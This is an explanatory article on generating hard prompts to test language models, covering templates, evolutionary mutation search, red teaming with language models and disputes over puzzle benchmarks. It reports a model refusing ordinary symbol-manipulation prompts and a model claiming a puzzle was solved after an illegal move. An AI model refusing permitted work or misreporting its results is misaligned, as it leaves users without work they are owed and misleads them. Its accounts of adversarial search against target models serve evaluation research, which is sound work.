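# Generating hard prompts to test language models

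## What a hard prompt is and how one is made

In language model testing, a hard prompt is one that a particular model is likely to get wrong, though it may be easy for another model. Evaluators create hard prompts because standard test sets become less informative as models come to answer nearly every question correctly, and because some failures are too rare to show up in a fixed set of a few hundred questions. To create them, evaluators fill in the blanks in a template, edit existing questions, or have another language model write questions from scratch.

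Here is a question from primary-school arithmetic: *A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 19 rolls. How many rolls are left?* The answer is 29. The model under test is the *target model*. The question and the rule for marking the response (say, "the last number in the response must be 29") make an *item*, and whatever applies the rule is the *grader*. A few lines of code can grade the baker question. When a response has no single right form, as with advice, a person or a second language model has to grade it, and both kinds of grader make mistakes.

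Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, so a single run is weak evidence of how hard a prompt is. If ten runs on the baker question give the correct answer, 29, nine times and 48 once, because the model left out the sale, the *pass rate* is 0.9. Runs can differ widely. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models to count two objects ("You have an apple and an orange") after several irrelevant numerical statements. The right answer was always 2. They drew five responses to each question and sorted them by length, which a single run per question would not have allowed. With five distracting statements in the prompt, DeepSeek R1 was right about 70% of the time in its shortest responses and about 30% of the time in its longest.

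### The loop

Most methods run some version of the same loop:

1. Start from a *seed*, meaning an existing item such as the baker question, or from a description, such as "two-step problems about shops".
2. Generate a prompt. The *generator* may put new numbers into a *template* ("A baker fills [a] trays with [b] rolls each"), make a *mutation*, which is an edit that turns the seed into a variant of itself, or write something new from the description alone (*free-form generation*).
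3. Apply a *validity check*: does the question have an answer, and does the grading rule contain the right one?
4. Run the target model on the prompt, preferably several times.
5. Grade the responses, then keep the item or throw it away. The survivors can serve as seeds for another round.

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, ran this loop on 100 grade-school problems much like the baker's. A language model rewrote each seed in seven ways and at five strengths. Six of the seven kinds of rewrite leave the answer unchanged: paraphrase, typing errors, new layout, irrelevant sentences, padding, and added instructions that conflict with the task. The seventh makes the question unanswerable, and the right response is to say so. Automatic checks then tested whether the numbers were preserved, and for most kinds of rewrite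 a language model judged whether the meaning was too. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 passed. Roughly one in five failed before any target model saw it, even though arithmetic problems are among the easiest to check for validity.

Golsefid kept every valid item, regardless of how the target models responded, and ran each one once per model. Other evaluators keep only the items that the target fails. This makes the set much harder, but the share of failures in it no longer measures how often the model fails.

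### Where the pieces came from

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) took questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and added one misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph. Their program swapped key words in the question for related ones, invented a fake answer of the same type as the real one, and combined the two into a statement. Crowdworkers then fixed the grammar and threw out any sentence that actually answered the question. In the baker's case, the added sentence might be *A butcher fills 9 trays with 5 pies each and sells 12 pies.* The average score of sixteen published systems fell from 75 to 36 on F1, a 0-to-100 measure of word overlap with the correct answer. The method was new in using an automatic adversary to measure understanding while requiring that people could still answer correctly.

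Those systems are obsolete, but newer models still have some of the same weakness. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added distracting passages to eleven test sets. With passages that a language model wrote to resemble the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 48.0. It lost less than five points on competition mathematics, but fell from 84 to 33 on one set of questions about retrieved documents. Lee and colleagues describe filtering out passages that help with the answer, which is different from Jia and Liang's condition that people still find the right answer. Some of the fall may therefore come from passages that would also mislead a careful reader.

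*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) introduced an evolutionary search for edits that change a model's answer but keep the text's meaning. The search started with 60 copies of a film review, each with one word replaced by a near-synonym. The target was a small classifier that labelled reviews positive or negative, and the probability it assigned to the wrong label was the copy's *fitness*, the score that determines which variants survive. Fitter copies were more likely to become parents. Each child took each of its words at random from one of two parents, then had one more word replaced, and the process ran for at most 20 generations. The search flipped the label in 97% of cases, compared with 52% when the same substitutions were applied greedily one after another. When volunteers labelled the altered reviews, 92.3% of their labels matched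 the original.

Later methods kept the search but changed where the replacement words came from. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes CLARE, which uses a language model to fill in masked words. Current models seem much less sensitive to rewording. None of the four models that Golsefid tested fell below 80% of its baseline accuracy under paraphrase at any strength. But nobody had optimized those paraphrases to make the models fail. Changing "sells" to "vends" in the baker question at random is a far weaker test than trying hundreds of synonyms and keeping the one the model handles worst.

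The next method relied on human writers. On the Dynabench platform, introduced in *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), a person types an example, sees the model's answer at once, and tries to find one that the model gets wrong but another person would get right. Other people then confirm the failures. The method came from *Adversarial NLI* (Nie and colleagues, 2019). Dynabench added an open, permanent version in which each round of writing starts against the current best model, so the test set never becomes final. Confirmed failures made up between 33% and 44% of all examples on Dynabench's first four tasks. The work was slow and expensive. In the later rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, fewer than one in ten attempts by crowdworkers produced a confirmed error, and an example cost about a dollar to write and validate.

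At that price, half a million tests would have cost half a million dollars. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, generated that many by having a language model continue a numbered list of questions to ask someone. The target, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, replied to each question, and a smaller trained classifier judged whether the reply was offensive. It flagged 18,444 replies, or 3.7%. Using models both to write all the tests and to grade the replies was new, but it made the results depend on the classifier's accuracy. People can weed out harmless replies flagged by mistake, but when the classifier misses offensive ones, whole kinds of failure stay hidden. The validity check was also minimal, since any text containing a question mark counted. Over the next four years, the main additions for questions that have a right answer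 were the checks in Golsefid's loop.

### What a low score can mean

Suppose three variants of the baker question each come back with a pass rate of 0.2.

In one variant, the baker fills 6,417 trays with 8,093 rolls each. The answer is 51,932,781, and most people would want paper to work it out and might still make a mistake. This variant requires more of the same ability as the original.

Another variant keeps the numbers and adds that the oven is 12 years old and cost 900 euros. The answer is still 29, and hardly any adult would hesitate. If the model now answers 17, it has a weakness that people do not share.

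In the last variant, the baker bakes 48 rolls and sells 59, and the answer key gives −11. The item is broken because a baker can't have −11 rolls left, and a model that fails it may have noticed an error that the item's author missed.

Pass rates alone don't distinguish these cases, but giving the item to people separates the large-numbers case from the old-oven case. Jia and Liang gave people a version of their test in which the added sentence did not depend on the target. Human scores fell from 92.6 to 89.2, while scores for the four systems they studied most closely fell from about 76 to about 43. A gap that large is good evidence that the weakness is in the systems, not the questions.

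The baker who sells more than he has is a less simple case, because whether the item is broken depends on the grading rule. With −11 in the key it is worthless. With a rule that rewards a response for noticing the impossibility, the same words make a fair item, and a hard one. When Golsefid graded impossible questions in this way, the three commercial models objected only 7 to 8% of the time and otherwise did the sum. (The models dated from 2024 and 2025. A small open model, otherwise the weakest of the four, objected 47% of the time.)

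Broken items are common even in carefully written test sets. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) report in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* that about 5% of the items in GSM8K, the standard collection of grade-school math problems, are broken, including one in which a farmer with ten stalls later has twenty. After they removed such items, models still failed on problems simple enough that one would expect no failures.

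The validity check may explain why two studies of typing errors got different results. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 in its thinking mode lost an average of 14.7 percentage points of accuracy when prompts contained keyboard slips, and the leading models' losses were worst on grade-school arithmetic. In Golsefid's test, the two strongest models, both older, lost almost no accuracy on misspelled problems. One possible reason is that Golsefid allowed only misspellings that left the numbers and meaning intact, whereas a slip that turns 19 rolls into 10 changes the correct answer. This is a guess, since the studies also used different models and produced the errors differently, but the discrepancy is worth looking into before concluding that a newer model is more fragile than an older one.

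Sometimes a model's responses show why it scored badly. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised competition problems in thirteen ways, including distorted syntax and visual encodings. GPT-5.4's score fell 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 8%, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell 52%. Claude's responses showed that it had refused to process most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Those refusals are failures to do the task, and a user would be right to mind them, but they are little evidence of whether the model can do the mathematics.

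### Finding, ranking and mapping

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can fail at all needs only one convincing failure, and so will put difficulty above everything else. Perez and colleagues did this by training the question-writing model with a reward each time the chatbot gave an offensive reply. The share of offensive replies rose from 3.7% to over 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the same word, because the generator kept repeating one pattern that worked. The questions were enough to prove that the chatbot could fail, but they were a poor guide to the ways it failed.

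Ranking models, by contrast, requires giving them all the same items, chosen without regard to how any one model did. Items that every model passes or every model fails are useless here, and all current models would presumably pass the original baker question. Jia and Liang give the clearest demonstration of what goes wrong when the items come from a search against one system. In a cruder version of their method, a program searched for the ten words that would most hurt one chosen system's performance when appended to the paragraph. The BiDAF ensemble came top with 60.9 when the search targeted the single Match-LSTM system, which scored 7.6, but came last with 2.7 when it was the target itself. The difficulty barely carried over from one system to another (evaluators call this carrying-over *transfer*), so the ranking mostly reflected which system the search had targeted.

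Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found a milder form of the same problem when they filtered existing test sets down to the items that were hard for a chosen model. Rankings changed with the choice of model, and the filter tended to select items on which human annotators disagreed, so comparisons between models depended on the most disputable labels. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, objected to the whole approach, arguing that a set built to defeat current models guarantees low scores and obscures the abilities it is supposed to measure. Kiela and colleagues acknowledged much of this risk. They proposed searching against several different models at once and continuing to report results from earlier rounds and ordinary test sets alongside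 the new items. These steps seem to be the minimum for ranking models.

An evaluator who wants to map the kinds of failure needs varied prompts. The aim is to find *failure modes*, recurring patterns of error that several failed items share, so a hundred versions of the old-oven question count as one finding. The untrained generator of Perez and colleagues, with its 3.7%, was more useful for this than the trained one, because its failures covered many subjects and could be sorted into groups. Golsefid's table of results maps failure in another way, by showing how rewriting the problems affects different models. Without any rewriting, gemini-2.5-flash got 94% of the problems right and gpt-4o-mini 89%, which makes them look similar. Irrelevant sentences and padding barely changed gemini-2.5-flash's score but lowered gpt-4o-mini's to below 70%.

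## Templates and problem generators with adjustable size

To generate items from a template, an evaluator writes the fixed text, the values each slot may take, any conditions the values must meet together, and a short program that computes the answer. New items then take almost no effort to produce, and each one comes with its correct answer.

### A worked template

The baker question from the previous section becomes:

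> A [shopkeeper] fills [a] trays with [b] [goods] each and sells [c] [goods]. How many [goods] are left?

The program draws the shopkeeper and the goods as a pair, so that bakers sell rolls and butchers sell pies. It draws *a* from 3 to 9, *b* from 4 to 12 and *c* from 5 to 60, with *c* smaller than *a* × *b*. The answer is *a* × *b* − *c*.

There are 3,528 ways to choose the three numbers, and 2,401 of them meet the condition. In the remaining third, the shopkeeper would sell the entire stock or more, which is how the broken item ended up with −11 rolls. Before any text is generated, the condition rules out some problems that the validity check would otherwise have to catch.

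Three instances:

- A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 31 rolls. How many rolls are left? (17)
- A butcher fills 9 trays with 7 pies each and sells 26 pies. How many pies are left? (37)
- A confectioner fills 5 trays with 11 tarts each and sells 14 tarts. How many tarts are left? (41)

To make the problem harder, the evaluator replaces the question with another step: "The [shopkeeper] packs the rest into bags of [d]. How many bags does that make?" The answer is now (*a* × *b* − *c*) / *d*, so the template must also require that *d* divides the remainder exactly. The remainders in the three instances, 17, 37 and 41, are all prime, so none of the instances can be extended this way and the program has to draw new numbers. It might produce a problem about a baker who fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each, sells 20 and packs the rest into bags of 4, which makes 7 bags.

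The harder template uses different numbers from the easier one, so a drop in the pass rate could come from the numbers as well as from the added step. To measure the effect of the added step alone, an evaluator should also ask the simple question with the harder version's numbers (28 rolls left).

### Tests without an answer key

Templates were in use before chatbots. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language systems roughly as programmers test software. Users list the abilities a task needs, such as handling negation or recognising names, and write up to three types of test for each.

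A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple items with known answers that tests one ability. For example, filling the template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" with every combination of the words listed for each slot produces sentences like "I didn't love the food". A program that labels opinions should call these sentences negative, but Google's commercial program failed on 76.4% of them.

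An *invariance test* makes a change that should not affect the response. When Ribeiro and colleagues swapped place names in tweets to airlines, the same program's output changed in 20.8% of cases. A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should move the response in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make it more positive, but the program scored tweets noticeably more positive after 34.6% of such additions.

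The three baker instances above are a minimum functionality test. Replacing the baker with a butcher while keeping the numbers makes an invariance test, and selling one more roll makes a directional test, since the answer has to fall by one. These two tests need no answer key, so they also work on unlabelled text. They are also weaker because they don't check answers against a key. For example, a model that leaves out the sale and answers 48 for both the baker and the butcher passes the invariance test.

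The main strength of such tests is that they isolate one ability. A research classifier built on BERT, an early language model, correctly classified 91.5% of film reviews that contained a negation, but it failed on 84.8% of template sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Presumably most reviews contain other clues to the writer's opinion, which the template removes.

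These systems are long out of date, but the test types are not. Six of Golsefid's seven rewrites were invariance tests in this sense.

### GSM-Symbolic

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and drew 50 instances of each. This produced 50 test sets of 100 questions, and the sets differed only in names and numbers. They kept the numbers close to the original ranges to test reasoning rather than long multiplication.

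A program confirmed that the original numbers met each template's conditions and led to the original answer, and people read ten instances per template. After running all the models, the researchers reread every question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. This finds wrong answer keys with little effort, since a wrong key makes good models fail together.

Scores varied from set to set. Gemma2-9B, a small open model from Google, scored over 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, even without random sampling. Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing the names. Most of the 25 models did better on the original questions than on the average new set, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a hint that GSM8K questions had leaked into the training data.

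Chance alone could produce a spread of this size. Gemma2-9B averaged 79%, and its score varied by 3 points (one standard deviation) between sets of 100 questions. A model with an independent 79% chance of answering each question correctly would vary by about 4. The spread still shows that a model can pass a question with one set of numbers and fail it with another, and that a single score on 100 questions is uncertain by several points.

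The same uncertainty weakens the evidence for a leak. The original score also comes from only 100 questions, and all 25 models answered the same 100, so their results are not independent. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that the drops are not statistically significant under the test that Ivanova and colleagues favour, which treats both scores as uncertain.

Adding clauses had a much larger effect. One template is a question about the price of a 60-minute phone call. The table shows the question and its answer at each level as clauses are added, along with three models' accuracy on the full set of templates at that level.

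| Version | Pricing rule added | Answer | Phi-3.5-mini | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One clause removed | $0.60 a minute | $36 | 87.6% | 94.4% | 93.6% |
| Standard | $0.50 a minute after 10 minutes | $31 | 82.1% | 94.9% | 92.7% |
| One clause added | $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes | $24 | 64.8% | 93.9% | 95.4% |
| Two clauses added | 25% off a bill over $10 | $18 | 44.8% | 88.0% | 94.0% |

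Two extra clauses halved the small model's score but did not change the score of o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one trained to write out long reasoning before it answers). Mirzadeh and colleagues interpret the falling scores as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning, but o1-preview's result doesn't fit that interpretation well.

The researchers did lower o1-preview's accuracy by adding a different kind of clause, which sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such clauses reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.1% and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%.

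The kiwi question is hard to misread, but some of the others are ambiguous. One is about how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins", and a careful person might wonder whether to leave out the donated items. Wording like this may cause part of the drop.

The newest models in the study date from 2024. The weakness has probably shrunk in mathematics since then, because irrelevant text did little harm to the newer Gemini models on math problems in the studies by Golsefid and by Lee and colleagues. Neither study repeated the original test, though, since neither used the GSM-Symbolic clauses, which are worded to suggest a specific wrong operation.

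### Setting the size by number

GSM-Symbolic required someone to write each extra clause by hand, but a generator with a size parameter makes a longer problem when the evaluator increases that parameter.

*DyVal* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) generates problems from graphs. For arithmetic, the graph is a tree with numbers at the tips and an operation at every join. The baker question is a small tree in which 6 and 8 meet at a multiplication, and the result meets 19 at a subtraction. The evaluator sets the tree's depth (how many levels it has) and width (how many branches meet at each join). The program then picks numbers and operations at random, computes the answer from the tips to the root, and describes the tree in sentences such as "The value of node A is 5." It can also shuffle the sentences, add irrelevant ones or add extra links. Similar graphs produce logic problems, with *true*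 and *false* at the tips.

With depth 4 and width 2, a tree has eight numbers and seven operations. If each number can take ten values and each operation can be one of six, there are about 28 trillion possible problems, so a model is very unlikely to have seen a given one before. Zhu and colleagues put the chance of drawing the same problem twice at around 10⁻¹⁵, but their formula gives about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is still negligible. Developers can still train a model on other problems from the same generator, though. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on DyVal problems, it improved on both DyVal's tasks and existing tests such as GSM8K.

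GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on arithmetic fell by 23% from the smallest size setting to the largest, and depth reduced accuracy more than any other setting. People also found the large problems hard. At the largest setting, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 beat the average of 82 volunteers with university degrees on most of the mathematical and logical tasks. These problems are hard because of their size, as multiplying 6,417 by 8,093 is, so failing them is not evidence of a weakness peculiar to language models.

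Phi-1.5 and WizardMath-13B had done well on standard tests, but they and two other smaller models scored zero on every task. Zhu and colleagues suspected poor training data or leaked test questions. The zeros look more like a failure to put the answer between the angle brackets that the prompt asked for, because some of the tasks have only *true* and *false* as possible answers, and a model that guessed would get about half of those right.

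Newer models still lose accuracy on long chains of easy steps. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 a starting number and a list of small multiplications and additions to apply in turn. All three became less accurate as the list grew, though Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed accurate on longer lists than the other two.

Planning puzzles also have adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, *n* disks of different sizes sit on one of three pegs, and the solver moves them all to another peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length. A simulator grades the response by playing its moves and rejecting the first illegal one, so it can accept any valid solution. It also catches responses that claim success after an illegal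 move. In a seven-disk case from *BeyondBench* (2025), which needs 127 moves, the response from the small model Qwen3-4B had an illegal move at step 23 and a claim at step 63 that all the disks had arrived.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, a group at Apple that included several of the GSM-Symbolic researchers used puzzles like these to argue that reasoning models have a hard limit. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles:

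- the Tower of Hanoi;
- Checker Jumping, in which two rows of *n* checkers swap places in (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves;
- Blocks World, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks;
- River Crossing, in which *n* actors and their *n* agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near another's agent unless their own agent is there too.

They took 25 responses at each size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models write) for most models.

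On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond some size, which depended on the puzzle and the model, the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write shorter reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. When the prompt gave the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi, the models failed at about the same size as without it.

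Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Claude Opus did most of the writing, by Lawsen's account. Lawsen objected that long solutions exceed the permitted response length and that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution.

The objection about length can be checked using Lawsen's estimate of about 10 tokens a move. At that rate, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000. Failures at 13 disks or more are therefore not evidence about reasoning, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped all sizes above 12 from the revised version of their paper. But most models had collapsed before 9 disks, and 8 disks need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts this in a corrected comment and suggests that the models chose to stop early, citing a transcript in which a model says it will stop "to avoid making this too long".

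Some responses surely ended with the model deciding to abbreviate its list of moves, but that can't be the usual explanation. Abbreviating would shorten the list without producing an illegal move, and Shojaee and colleagues report that at 8 disks the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy from a small number of trials. This is good evidence that the models know the method, but it doesn't show much about whether they can carry it out for hundreds of moves, since the program is a textbook exercise they have probably seen many times.

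In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether the limit on response length explains the failures on Tower of Hanoi. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position it had reached. Each response was short, but the model still began to fail at around 8 disks. When two copies of the model took turns, problems started at 4 disks, mostly because the copies kept moving disks back and forth. There were only ten runs per size, but the result makes the length limit an unlikely cause of the failures at 8 disks.

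What remains in dispute is whether "collapse" is the right word. Raju and Netrapalli think that small errors pile up over a long task until one of them tips the model into writing a wrong token. They derive a formula for accuracy with two adjustable numbers: *r*, a rate of noise per token, and *q*, roughly the number of ways in which an error can go. When *q* is 2 the formula reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (*r c*²)),

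where *c* is the length of the task. Take *r* = 0.0001 as an illustration. Accuracy is then 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. Those lengths double each time, as they do with each extra disk, so on a chart with disks along the bottom the model would go from near-perfect to near-zero in three steps. Nothing special happens to its reasoning at any of them.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight tasks and report a close fit for most, with some systematic deviations and one outright failure. The formula would also explain why telling the models the method didn't help, since knowing a method doesn't make a model execute it more accurately. It doesn't obviously explain why the models write less working as the puzzles get too big. The Hanoi result seems real, but it seems to show only that the 2025 models could not reliably carry out a few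 hundred dependent steps in text, which is a narrower finding than the Apple group's title suggests.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to nine puzzles and includes reasoning models such as Kimi K2. It again describes a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi, which it attributes to small errors that compound until the model loses track of the disks.

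The River Crossing result has held up much less well. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three, which makes the puzzle unsolvable with six or more pairs, and counted every response to those puzzles as a failure. The generator produced many broken items like the one in the previous section because its size parameter exceeded the solvable range. One more condition in the generator would have prevented this. The revised paper keeps only sizes below six pairs and describes the problem as a change in the puzzle's dynamics. It argues that the finding survives because the models mostly failed from three pairs on, and three pairs can be solved in 11 moves.

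Not every model of the time failed this way. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions, and it had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two. It also reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The hardest cases by far were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The puzzle with 100 pairs takes many more moves, but almost any sensible plan succeeds with the larger boat. Evaluators can set a puzzle's size, but they still have to measure how difficult it is.

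### What a template leaves out

Templates are most useful when an evaluator already suspects a specific weakness. If the evaluator thinks a model is misled by irrelevant numbers, or makes mistakes on the fourth step of a calculation, a template can produce hundreds of matched pairs of problems that differ only in that respect, with known answers. Templates can also produce simple instructions that code can grade, such as "answer in exactly [n] sentences", and combining several in one request makes it harder. Templates don't work where no program can compute the answer, as with most requests for advice.

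Testers have to get their ideas about what might fail from something other than the template. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people with experience in language technology about two hours to test a program that detects duplicate questions. Those without help found an average of 2.2 bugs worth investigating. Those with a list of abilities to consider found 5.5, and those with both the list and a template tool found 6.2. The group with the template tool wrote about 27 times as many cases per test as the group without help, but most of the gain in bugs found seems to have come from the list's guidance on where to look, and little from the extra cases.

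When Ribeiro and colleagues spent five hours with the Microsoft team behind a commercial opinion-labelling program, the team proposed tests that the researchers had not thought of, including hashtags like "#IHateYou" and wishes like "I wish it was good". The template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" could produce a million sentences without including either kind of test. CheckList lets a language model suggest words for a slot, but the rest of the sentence stays the same. Having a model edit the whole prompt can change the rest too.

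The baker template has the same limitation. None of its 2,401 combinations includes a customer who returns a roll or buys half a dozen, so a model that treats half a dozen as five could answer them all correctly.

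## Mutation and selection

In a mutation search, a program can change an existing item anywhere in its text. It tests the target model on each edited version and bases the next round of edits on the versions the model failed most often. A change that makes an item slightly harder stays in, and later changes build on it.

### The parts of a search

Alzantot and colleagues combined mutation with *crossover*, which means building a child from two parents. They stored every copy of a film review as a list with the same number of words, so the child could take the word at each position from either parent. Two freely worded questions don't line up word for word. Recent searches mostly store prompts as ordinary text and ask a language model to rewrite or merge them.

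Fitness can be anything that a program can compute from the target's output. The simplest choice is the pass rate, with lower values counting as fitter. This measure is coarse because ten runs can give only eleven different values, and if the target passes the seed and all its variants ten times out of ten, the search cannot rank them. Some models also report the probability of each possible next word, which gives a finer measure. If an edit raises the probability of a wrong answer from 0.1% to 2%, ten runs will probably all still be correct, but the reported probability will show the change.

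The most common selection rule is called (μ + λ), read "mu plus lambda". Here μ is the number of prompts that survive each generation and λ is the number of new variants. Parents and children compete together, and the best μ go on. If *P*(*g*) is the population at generation *g* and *C*(*g*) is the set of its children that pass the validity check, then

*P*(*g* + 1) = the μ fittest members of *P*(*g*) ∪ *C*(*g*).

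Under the related (μ, λ) rule, the parents drop out and only the children compete. With the (μ + λ) rule, the best score never gets worse, but a prompt that once scored well by luck stays in the population unless the evaluator runs it again.

If μ is small, all later prompts descend from a few ancestors and tend to resemble each other. If μ is large, the search uses many runs on unpromising variants. The search ends after a fixed number of generations, at a time limit, or when the fitness passes a threshold.

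### Two generations of the baker question

The table shows a (2 + 4) search that starts from the baker question. The correct answer must stay 29. Fitness is the pass rate over ten runs, and lower is better. The pass rates are invented for illustration.

| Prompt | Origin | Pass rate | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Seed.** A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 19 rolls. How many rolls are left? | | 1.0 | Drops out after generation 1 |
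| **A.** A baker fills half a dozen trays with 8 rolls each and sells 19 rolls. How many rolls are left? | Seed, new wording for a number | 0.9 | Survives generation 1 |
| **B.** How many rolls are left if a baker sells 19, having filled 6 trays with 8 rolls each? | Seed, new order | 0.8 | Survives generations 1 and 2 |
| **C.** A baker with a 12-year-old oven fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 19 rolls. How many rolls are left? | Seed, irrelevant detail | 1.0 | Drops out |
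| **D.** A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells all but 19 rolls. How many rolls are left? | Seed, new wording for the sale | not run | Fails the validity check |
| **E.** How many rolls are left if a baker sells 19, having filled half a dozen trays with 8 rolls each? | Crossover of A and B | 0.6 | Survives generation 2 |
| **F.** A baker fills half a dozen blue trays with 8 rolls each and sells 19 rolls. How many rolls are left? | A, irrelevant detail | 0.9 | Drops out |
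| **G.** How many rolls are left if a baker sells 19, having filled 6 trays with 8 rolls each and swept the floor? | B, irrelevant detail | 1.0 | Drops out |
| **H.** How many trays are left if a baker sells 19 rolls, having filled 6 trays with 8 rolls each? | B, new question | not run | Fails the validity check |

In generation 1, the seed competes with A, B and C, and the search keeps B and A. In generation 2, those two compete with E, F and G. The search keeps E, a crossover that combines two changes that each made the question a little harder. It also keeps B, because only E beats it. A (2, 4) search would have dropped B and kept F, because it discards parents.

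The answer to D is now 19. If D had reached the target model, the grader would have marked every correct response as a failure. D would have had the best fitness in the table and become a parent of the next generation, which is how selection favours broken items.

### Evol-Instruct

Another way to make a prompt harder is to ask a language model to do it. *WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, which turns simple instructions into complex ones using six operations. Five make an instruction more demanding, and the sixth replaces it with a new one. The table shows them applied to "Write a notice saying that the bakery is closed on Monday."

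| Operation | What the language model has to do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add constraints | Add a requirement | …in no more than 40 words |
| Deepening | Ask for more depth or breadth | …and explain how regular customers can still get bread |
| Concretizing | Replace general terms with specific ones | Write a notice saying that the rye-bread counter is closed on Monday for an oven repair |
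| Increase reasoning steps | Require more steps of thought | Write a notice giving the bakery's reopening time, if a 30-hour repair starts at 8 a.m. on Monday |
| Complicate input | Attach data, such as a table or code | …using the attached table of opening hours |
| In-breadth evolving | Write a new, rarer instruction from the same field | Write a care label for a sourdough starter that is sold by post |

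To make training data, the program started from 52,000 instructions. For each one, it picked one of the six operations at random and had ChatGPT carry it out. Operations such as adding constraints could add at most 10 to 20 words at a time. Four rounds produced about 250,000 instructions. A rewrite was discarded as failed if it added nothing to the original, if it copied phrases from the rewriting prompt, if its response consisted only of punctuation and filler words, or if its response was under 80 words long and contained "sorry".

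Evol-Instruct mutates instructions but does not select for difficulty, because no target model's failures influence which instructions are kept. If anything, its filter favors easier instructions, since the "sorry" rule discards the ones ChatGPT had trouble with, and an evaluator would want to examine those.

The useful operations also depend on the field. For example, requiring a faster algorithm can make a programming task harder, but it doesn't apply to a request for advice. *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024) therefore uses a language model to choose the operations for each instruction. The model lists ways to make the instruction more complex, plans how to combine them, carries out the plan and reviews the result.

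Hui, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers*, found that repeated rewriting can make instructions less useful for training. They ran three rounds of Evol-Instruct with a small Llama model (8 billion parameters) and a large one (70 billion). The small model's instructions became harder more quickly. By the third round, another language model rated nearly 70% of its general instructions "very hard", and a model trained on that round's output got worse at following instructions and writing code. Hui and colleagues attribute this to instructions that had become too complex to understand. A rating of "very hard" doesn't distinguish demanding instructions from muddled ones, so an evaluator who uses these rewriting operations still has to test the resulting prompts on the target model and check that they make sense.

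### Searching for a bad paraphrase

Golsefid's target models coped well with paraphrases that nobody had chosen for difficulty. In *SECA*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) searched for paraphrases that cause errors. In one example, they rephrase "What is the value of *p* in 24 = 2*p*?" as "If doubling the value of *p* results in 24, what is *p*?"

They used multiple-choice exam questions and picked the most likely wrong option for each. The search looks for the wording that gives this option the highest probability, while a checker model confirms that the meaning has not changed. Each round has four steps:

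1. A cheap language model writes several rewordings of each current candidate. Its instructions vary at random so that the rewordings differ.
2. The program reads off the probability that the target gives to the wrong option and discards every rewording that doesn't beat the best so far.
3. A stronger language model checks the rest against the original question. The two must imply each other and have the same meaning and the same correct answer, and the rewording may neither add nor omit information.
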